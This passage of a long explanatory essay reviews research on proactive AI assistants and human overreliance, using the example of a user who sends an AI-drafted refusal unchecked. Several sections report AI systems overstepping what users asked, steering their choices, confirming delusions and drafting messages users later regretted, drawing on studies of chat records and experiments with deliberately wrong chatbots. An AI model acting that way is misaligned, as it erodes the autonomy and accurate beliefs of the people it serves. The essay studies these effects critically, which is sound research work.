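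A more basic problem is that whether a user accepts a suggestion is a poor sign of whether they have lost anything. Ruth accepted her draft, so this kind of system would record a success. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) similarly argues that robots can erode people's autonomy by anticipating what they want and sparing them effort, even as scores for engagement and efficiency improve.

Older health apps came closer to counting a suggestion's later effects against it. HeartSteps, which encouraged people to walk, aimed for an average of two activity suggestions a day to limit the burden on users and keep them from growing used to the suggestions, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021). The algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) sent walking suggestions less often when they had a delayed effect, with the aim of getting people to walk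 more.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. To build the training examples, they took code that people had written, used a language model to score how predictable each continuation was, and kept the longest stretch that stayed above a set likelihood. In a study with 18 people, the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than a conventional one, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study did not measure whether participants thought harder about the choices left to them.

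An assistant using this approach might begin the reply to Tom's invitation with "Hi Tom, thanks so much for asking" and stop before the yes or no. But the approach leaves the user the choices that are hard to predict, and those are not always the ones that matter to the user. If Ruth had turned down the last six invitations, a model with access to that history could easily predict another refusal and might write that too.

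### Learning when a user wants help

People differ in how much initiative they want from an assistant, so a single threshold will not suit everyone. *Vision* (2026) proposes that an assistant should also consider what it is unsure about. A home assistant might dim the lights automatically if it has often seen the user dim them in the same situation, but only suggest dimming them in a new situation.

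An assistant cannot learn such habits before someone starts using it, and early mistakes may lead people to switch the feature off. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to solve this with simulated people. They took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on American census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, an assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome and why, and described how they would have liked the assistant to behave.

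Researchers produced about 100,000 examples, sorted by five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which areas of life to prioritise, how much control to leave the user, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the setting. They used the examples to train a model small enough to run on a phone.

The assistant then adapts to its real user, who can accept, reject or ignore each suggestion, rate it from 1 to 5 on each kind of preference, and add a comment. If the user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or gives a rating below 3, the software adjusts the model without retraining it. It adds a small correction to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a reply, to move the model towards what the user asked for. Repeated complaints strengthen the correction, and it fades when no new feedback supports it.

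Before the assistant adapted to individuals, training on the simulated population raised how often its choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes from 14% to 82%. A coin toss would match about half the time. GPT-4.1 also played the users in that test. When other models played them, agreement was only 40% with one and 55% with another. Increasing the training population from 100 to 1,000 people did not further improve timing.

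Tests with real people gave weaker support. When 34 participants compared pairs of responses in illustrated everyday scenes, they preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. They had not used the assistant in daily life, and the responses were personalised to the preferences of fictional people.

The feedback is also incomplete. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant gets a reaction from the user when it makes a suggestion, but gets none when it stays silent, even if help would have been welcome. A system that learns only from which suggestions users accept will favour the moments when people find it easiest to say yes.

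### How people react to unrequested help

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people mind this kind of initiative. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked American workers to imagine preparing a presentation. In the first experiment, 761 people read that they had either asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, or received an unrequested offer from one of them. In the second, 571 people read about an AI tool that helped on request, offered help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft without asking.

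Participants then rated how threatening the help felt, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they would be to accept it. The table shows the average ratings for AI help.

| Experiment | How the AI help came about | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The worker asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First | The AI offered | 2.70 | 4.91 |
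| Second | The worker asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second | The AI offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second | The AI produced a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help felt more threatening in both experiments, and people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again. Waiting for permission did not reduce the threat, which suggests that an approval button may do little for someone who already dislikes the interruption. However, the effects were small. In the second experiment, the way the help arrived accounted for about 2% of the variation in threat. Participants also only imagined the event and reported how they expected to feel.

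In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026), researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, had people use a working assistant. They studied users who were bored with their feed but couldn't say what they wanted instead. The assistant began with an observation, such as that the feed was about 75% food and fashion and the user tended to pause on travel posts. It then offered three or four options, including more travel, less food or a surprise, and a box for typing something else. It asked at most one follow-up question before gradually mixing new posts into the feed.

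This pattern gives the user options instead of an instruction. Fourteen people used it, while another fourteen used a chat assistant that waited for them to speak. The first group looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post, compared with 4.1 in the other group. They rated their control over the feed at 5.14 out of 7, compared with 4.89, and their sense of agency at 5.43, compared with 4.07.

The difference in control was not statistically significant, but the two designs may still differ. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about half a point lower to one point higher with the assistant that spoke first. That assistant spoke only after the user had tapped a floating button, so its opening remark was partly requested. Only the assistant that spoke first offered ready-made options, so the results don't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect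 of the options.

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) tested a creative writing system that prepared suggestions when a writer stopped typing for 20 seconds and announced them with a small badge. Eleven engineers wrote short stories with this system and with an ordinary chatbot. Their reactions were mixed. They felt better able to express themselves with the system than with the chatbot, and their ratings of control and ownership did not differ significantly between the two.

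Some participants still found the system intrusive. One participant in the wider project liked suggestions about phrasing but said that getting unrequested ideas for themes felt as if "my territory was invaded". Another called the system meddlesome but found its background thinking helpful. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that others may have felt freer to refuse suggestions because they had put no effort into a prompt and so were not invested in the answer. This might explain why their sense of ownership held up, but the study did not test it.

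The studies may disagree partly because help implies different things about the person in different settings. An offer to fix a work presentation can imply that the person who made it is not up to the job, whereas few people take pride in the mix of posts in their feed. The writer who accepted help with phrasing but resented help with themes made a similar distinction within a single task. The form of the help may also matter, since a list of options leaves more to the user than a finished draft, and so may whether the user tapped a button to request it. No experiment has varied these features separately. The studies also asked about different feelings, and a person can feel threatened by an offer while remaining fully in control of whether to accept it.

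On this reading, Ruth might welcome an alert about the television but resent one about Tom, even if both were accurate and equally polite, because how she answers a friend is more her own business.

### Feeling in control without deliberating

None of these ratings measures deliberation. Xie and Qi asked people whether they felt in control of the direction of their browsing and whether they could change it at any time. Someone could agree strongly with both and still tap the first option without considering the rest. Most people in the group with options typed nothing, which made the system easy to use but doesn't show how carefully they chose.

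The options can also steer a person who feels free to choose. An assistant following this pattern might tell Ruth that Tom has invited her on Friday and that she has three late meetings this week, then offer to accept, decline or propose another day. This would give her more say than the finished refusal did. But the assistant would still have chosen to mention the meetings and leave out the supper she cancelled in the spring.

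Conversely, help that annoys someone may leave their thinking unaffected, or even prompt them to think more. One engineer in the writing study decided they did not need unrequested help because "the thought process itself has value". The system's timing made this conflict likely, because a writer who pauses for 20 seconds may be stuck or may be thinking, and the software could not distinguish the two.

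People may also begin to deliberate less before any suggestion arrives. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied AI help that appeared when a system estimated that users needed it. Some participants' accounts suggested that they had started to defer judgment or put off acting in the hope of being helped. The cost d applies only when the assistant makes a suggestion, so it would not include any thinking that Ruth put off while she waited for one from her phone.

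## Why people accept suggestions without checking them

Before she pressed Send, Ruth could have opened Tom's message or asked herself whether she really was tired. Either check would have taken less than a minute. Psychologists have studied missed checks like hers since the 1990s, first among people flying simulated aircraft and more recently among people doing tasks with a chatbot available.

### Errors with automatic aids

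The older research was on warning systems far simpler than a language model, so it is included here as history, but its terms are still used. Its main subject was automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator. The students had to keep a moving target centred, watch four gauges, and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the instruments never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

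Students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Researchers call these errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following 65% of its wrong instructions even though their instruments showed otherwise.

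A personal assistant's user can make both kinds of error. If the assistant doesn't flag a friend's message and the user never reads it, that is an error of omission. If Ruth wasn't tired, sending the draft was an error of commission, because she had better evidence of how tired she was than her calendar provided.

The aid still improved the students' overall results. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a report on this research for NASA. On average they thought the aid was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in it doesn't explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today likened this to the way people clap less loudly in a group than alone.

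Trained pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a false message announced an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Reminders to check had little effect. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants, and it made no difference. Telling students in training that they must verify every instruction didn't help either, and giving them a partner didn't help. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions students obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce.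 A line under Ruth's draft asking her to review it might also have little effect.

People can also neglect automation that could help them. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" and called over-reliance "misuse". They found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, often because designers had ignored how rare the condition was when they set the alarm. In the earlier sleep disorder example, two in three flags were wrong for the same reason. Users may therefore learn to ignore an assistant that interrupts with many poor guesses, but they have little reason to keep checking one that is nearly always right.

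### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Two lines of research from before the current chatbots seem to disagree about whether people trust algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 predictions from a statistical model, each followed by the true result. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

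Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a human. The researchers give the example of a driver who thinks little of picking a slow route to work but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included predicting how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The paper also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

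The findings are compatible if people start with some trust in algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. Dietvorst's participants saw the failures because they learned the true result each time. A personal assistant's user also sees some failures, such as a hotel booked for the wrong night, but Ruth never finds out what the supper she missed would have been like. Algorithm aversion may therefore protect people well on errands with a clear result but poorly on matters of everyday judgment.

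Being able to edit a suggestion may weaken the aversion even when people see mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A draft reply can be edited this way. Ruth could have changed a word or two and felt that the message was hers, while leaving the refusal as it was.

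### Puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on unchecked advice. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes a moment's thought. In a made-up example, a kettle and a mug cost £22 together, and the kettle costs £20 more than the mug. Many people think the mug costs £2, but it costs £1.

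Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a now outdated model) as often as they liked. They did not know that hidden instructions controlled its answers. For each puzzle, the software chose at random whether the chatbot would give the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. Most reports of the study quote the resulting gain of about 25 percentage points and loss of about 15. Both figures include puzzles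 on which participants never consulted the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%.

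However, the high follow rate overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" bad advice would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because random assignment ensures that the chatbot caused it. Answers also don't show how much thought went into them. A participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

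People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did better on a short reasoning test were less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI is mixed. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle everyone did without the chatbot, 33% of these participants answered correctly, compared with 47% of those without a deadline. They consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for the others, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time against 75%). But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found more surrender under time pressure.

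Good advice especially helped people in a hurry. Under the deadline, those who consulted the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71% when the chatbot was right, more than double what participants managed alone in the same time. Their accuracy was 12% when the chatbot was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants had a reason to check the advice. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they answered correctly, and were told immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

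| Group | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback also made people much more accurate when they worked alone, so bad advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong", but wrong advice harmed even the participants with the strongest reasons to check.

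Shaw and Nave always combined the rewards with the feedback, so their results cannot show the effect of either one alone. This matters for an assistant like Ruth's. Ruth already has a reason to care about Friday because Tom is her friend, but she gets no feedback.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people gave right answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

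The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, because they wanted the AI to be wrong. They used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got questions about them wrong almost every time. More capable models often answered most of the questions correctly, though GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one, about a character's car.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from the first one. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

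In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Participants with AI access had to request its advice in the fourth experiment, while in the fifth it appeared automatically beside every question. The table compares these two experiments.

| How the advice arrived | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
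|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people were somewhat more willing to decline, and they asked the AI less often if they had a choice. But people with AI advice available still declined far less often than people without it. In all three experiments with money at stake, money and AI advice affected declining more or less separately, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money.

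People with AI scored lower than people without it, who got more than a quarter of all the questions right, so some of those with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. They didn't notice the loss. In the third experiment, without money at stake, people with AI got 10% of answers right, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6.

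The automatic display is the condition closest to a proactive suggestion. When advice comes only on request, a person who wants to think first can choose not to ask. Ruth had no such choice, because her assistant's advice reached her before Tom's message did. The fifth experiment suggests that advice can replace people's uncertainty even when they have not asked for it. Participants in the fourth experiment had requested advice on about five of the six questions, though, so the change was not large, and being free not to ask had offered them little protection.

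Leaving a message until the morning, or replying "can I tell you tomorrow?", is an everyday way of saying "I don't know." Ruth might have done either with an invitation she felt unsure about. When a refusal is already written and has a Send button, it is easier to reply at once, before she notices that she is undecided.

### When following the advice is reasonable

A good reply to all of this is that people follow AI advice because it is usually right, and the researchers made it wrong without telling them. It is sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right, even if this sometimes leads to a mistake. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best choice when the system is more accurate than the person. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

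Their figures show how reliable an adviser has to be. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Access to it then adds 25 points with probability p and costs 15 points with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in accuracy is

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

The expected gain from consulting the AI is positive when p, the chance that the AI is right, is greater than 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. (The unrounded results of the first experiment give 36%.) If the AI is right 95% of the time, the expected gain is 23 points. Even the rigged chatbot, which was wrong on half of the puzzles, raised the average score from about 46% to 51%.

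An adviser can help even when it is wrong more often than right. Someone who copied every answer would benefit only if the AI were more accurate than they were, which here means right more than about 46% of the time. The participants could benefit from a less accurate AI because they rejected some of its wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones.

The threshold also depends on how well people do without help. Among people given rewards and feedback, right advice added 16.8 points and wrong advice subtracted 18.7, so the chatbot had to be right about 53% of the time for them to break even. In the comparison group, the figure was about 31%. These estimates are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they show that people who put effort into their own answers have more to lose from a poor adviser.

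The same reply applies to the film questions. Participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents by copying it and nothing by declining to answer. That expectation was mistaken, but it could reasonably have come from experience with other chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues say that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable, but their participants had no way of knowing that in advance.

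The participants had no way to tell that these questions were unlike the ones AI usually gets right. Personal assistants create the same problem because one assistant handles refunds, travel and friendships in the same fluent style. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Shaw suggests that people who find AI reliable for structured tasks such as coding may start to rely on it for things like mental health, where they have no idea how accurate it is.

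### What the break-even leaves out

The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. That is fair for puzzles, but an assistant's mistakes range from a dull restaurant to a missed hospital appointment. Suppose that a wrong answer does k times as much harm, point for point, as a right answer does good. The AI is then worth consulting when

p > 15k ÷ (25 + 15k)

If k is 10, the assistant must be right about 86% of the time, and if k is 100, about 98%. A user who has seen only small mistakes may think the assistant is well above the threshold even when it isn't for the rare, serious ones.

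The break-even also compares consulting the AI with not consulting it, but Ruth's real alternative was to read the suggestion and then check it. Suppose an assistant gets the date wrong in one hotel booking out of 50, and each mistake costs $300. Skipping the check then costs $6 per booking on average, while a glance at the date takes a few seconds. It makes sense to let this assistant book the hotel, but not to approve the booking without looking. Approving without looking does make sense for a cheap purchase that is easy to return, because checking may be more trouble than the occasional mistake. Whether someone relies too much on an assistant therefore depends on how much effort a check takes as well as on how often the assistant is right.

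People usually check when they feel unsure, and AI access seems to weaken that feeling. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants' confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. They were still more likely to be right when they felt surer, but their confidence was little help in spotting a particular piece of bad advice.

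Tom's invitation raises a more basic problem, because the calculation only works if there is a right answer, and there may not be one. One could define p as the probability that Ruth would agree with the suggestion after thinking it over, but once she has accepted it without thinking, nobody can observe whether she would have agreed.

### How far puzzles and film trivia resemble daily life

These experiments are good evidence that a ready answer can replace a person's own thinking, and that people can be more confident and less accurate as a result. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens at home, when the advice is about people's own lives. Participants had no personal interest in the price of an imaginary mug or the colour of a turtle, and the money at stake was trivial. They also used the AI for only a few minutes, while someone who uses an assistant for months might learn where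 it tends to go wrong.

Some differences suggest that everyday users would resist bad advice better. Ruth cares about Tom and knows things about their friendship that no database contains. Logg and colleagues found that people favoured algorithms less when the alternative was their own estimate. Ruth might therefore have been more critical of the draft if she had made up her own mind first.

Other differences suggest that people may check an assistant's suggestions less than participants checked their puzzle answers. Participants could check those answers with simple arithmetic, and they knew that someone was testing their reasoning. Someone who gets an evening notification has no obvious way to check it and no sense of being tested, and it may be one of a dozen that day. It also comes from an assistant that has probably been right about many other things.

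Most participants who answered the film questions had little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer, whereas Ruth knows better than her assistant whether she is tired. That should make her harder to mislead, but only if she stops to ask herself. The pilots in the simulator also had better evidence from five other indicators than from the false fire message, but they still shut down the engine.

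## What follows when people take personal advice from AI

In several other recent studies, the advice was about people's own health, work and relationships rather than puzzles or film questions. In one, researchers asked participants weeks later whether they had acted on the advice. Nearly all of this research covers chatbots that people chose to consult, so it is better evidence about what happens after someone takes advice than about unprompted suggestions like the one Ruth received.

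### How many people ask

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has instead counted requests for advice in its own chat records.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 6% of them, the user asked what they should do in their own life ("Should I…?") rather than for general information. Of these conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

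The share of users who ever ask for advice must be higher than 6%, because someone whose sampled chat was about a spreadsheet may ask about a divorce the next day. If every user asked for advice in 6% of their chats, 71% would ask at least once in 20 chats (1 − 0.94²⁰). The true figure is probably lower, since some people ask often and others never do.

### A trial that followed people home

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people act on advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o.

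In eight versions, participants discussed one of their own problems with the model. These versions covered every combination of three settings: whether the model was told to put safety first, whether it was told to give concrete advice, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither of the other settings made a reliable difference.

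Another model rated the main advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to carry out. Participants followed advice with high or very high stakes in more than 60% of cases. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely on AI less when more is at risk, and that developers should provide safeguards instead of leaving caution to users.

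That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and they did not measure whether the advice was right. Someone who retrained for a new career on good advice would count as following high-stakes advice, and might have been wise to follow it. As the break-even calculation for puzzles showed, an adviser needs to be more accurate when a mistake would do more harm, so whether these people relied too much on GPT-4o depends on how good its high-stakes advice was.

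### What "followed the advice" might mean

The 76% figure is self-reported, and nobody checked whether people had really called their sister or updated their CV. Some may have said yes to please the researchers. Others may have truthfully reported following GPT-4o's advice when it told them to do something they already planned to do, such as see a doctor.

The surprisingly high control figure has two possible explanations. People may tend to say they followed advice after any pleasant chat, so much of the 76% may reflect that habit. But GPT-4o also gave suggestions in the hobby chats, about four for every ten exchanges, and people may really have tried the board game or the new running route. The trial can't separate these explanations. It lacked both a group that received no advice and a group that talked to a friend, so it can't show whether people follow AI advice more readily than advice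 from other people.

The effect of personal details is the finding most relevant to personal assistants. It was small, with about four more people in every hundred following the advice when the model had those details, but Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it may be larger for products that remember many conversations. The advice may simply have fitted people better when the model knew more about them. The details were largely accurate, because participants had just provided them in questionnaires. A personal assistant also relies on guesses, such as that Ruth was tired, and the trial did not test whether people follow advice just as readily when it is based on a wrong guess.

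A single session also gives people little chance to learn when to distrust an adviser, or to get used to obeying it. People with more chatbot experience were more likely to follow the advice, which may reflect habit. It could equally mean that people who find AI useful use it more.

### Well-being and harmful advice in the trial

Following the advice left people no better off than chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants whose chatbot had their personal details did better at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group.

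People who said they had followed the advice reported feeling better than those who had not. This was just as true of people who followed advice about hobbies, so the benefit may come from acting on any suggestion, or the sort of people who act on suggestions may feel better anyway.

The trial also found no sign of widespread harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, and the rates were similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. A separate model checked every chatbot message before the participant saw it, and blocked and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the blocked messages and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

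This is reassuring about everyday problems, but ordinary chatbots do not have this particular filter, and the review covered only messages that the filter had caught. The professionals who graded the filter's training examples often disagreed about what was harmful, and the researchers dropped the examples with the widest disagreement, so its 96% accuracy applies to fairly clear cases. A message can also be harmless in general but wrong for the person who reads it. Advice to keep Friday free would pass a safety check even if Ruth would have been happier at Tom's.

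### Three kinds of distortion in Claude conversations

The trial measured whether people felt better but did not examine whether their choices were their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were not making their own choices. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation with an AI can contribute to any of these. Suppose a man asks whether his girlfriend is manipulating him. If the AI says yes based only on his account, it may distort his beliefs. If it says he should put protecting himself before talking to her, it may distort his value judgments. If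 it writes an angry message and he sends it unchanged, it may distort his actions.

All three could apply to Ruth's invitation. The assistant treated her tiredness as a fact, put rest ahead of friendship, and wrote a refusal she might not have written.

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as most coding help. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. A further step grouped and summarized similar conversations. The table gives the criteria for a "severe" rating and, from Anthropic's summary of the study, the approximate share of all conversations at each level.

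| What the AI may distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

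The great majority of conversations showed no meaningful potential for distortion. But if the rate of severe cases were the same, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Distorted actions are the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common at the mild and moderate levels. This is partly because a severe rating requires someone to hand over decisions across much of their life. One refusal drafted for Ruth would probably count as mild at most. The mild and moderate cases may therefore be more relevant to personal assistants than the severe ones.

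The potential for distortion varied widely by subject. The paper reports moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, while the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The figure was roughly 5% to 6% for society and culture and for health, and close to zero for software development, which featured in about 40% of conversations.

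The severe rates are less precise than they look. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a random guess would do so at least half the time. Small errors can also distort the rates for rare categories, as with the rare sleep disorder earlier. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations as severe for actions, those mistakes would make up 60% of its severe cases. The rates could also be too low, because the first model removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

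### From potential to actual harm

These ratings measure potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor could use this power to override what the patient wants, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may get exactly what they wanted to say. Chat records seldom show what a person values, so they seldom show whether a conversation caused any distortion.

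Users sometimes return and tell the assistant what happened. The researchers counted a distortion as actual when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found actual distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations (about 1 in 5,600) and of beliefs in 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), but none of value judgments in that week's data. Their figures imply that about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions also contained signs of actual distortion, compared with about 10% for beliefs.

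Most of the actions users regretted were messages. They sent partners, former partners and relatives texts that Claude had drafted or coached them through writing, and some soon wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition or that the message "wasn't me". Some messages led to rejection or made a quarrel worse. In the wider group of conversations about actions, ready-made scripts were the most common pattern, and personal relationships were the most common subject. Users usually asked for the scripts and rarely objected to them.

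The model that summarised the conversations wrote these phrases as illustrations, so they are not exact quotations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that summaries from the same tool tend to overstate harm and cannot show how common a behaviour is. The rates in the table do not have this problem, because they come from the separate ratings.

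On the other hand, the count of actual harm is probably too low. A user who regrets a message may never tell Claude about it, and one who doesn't recognise the harm can't report it. Ruth's case would not show up in such a study. She pressed Send, and if she later found out that Tom had lost his job, she would be more likely to ring him than to complain to her assistant.

A broader study of Claude use suggests that people generally adapt what it writes instead of using it word for word. Researchers at Stanford University used the same tool on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, they found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, but in nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction while Claude assisted. Many of these tasks were professional work, where people may edit more carefully than they do in an emotional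 exchange of texts.

### Why users rate these conversations highly

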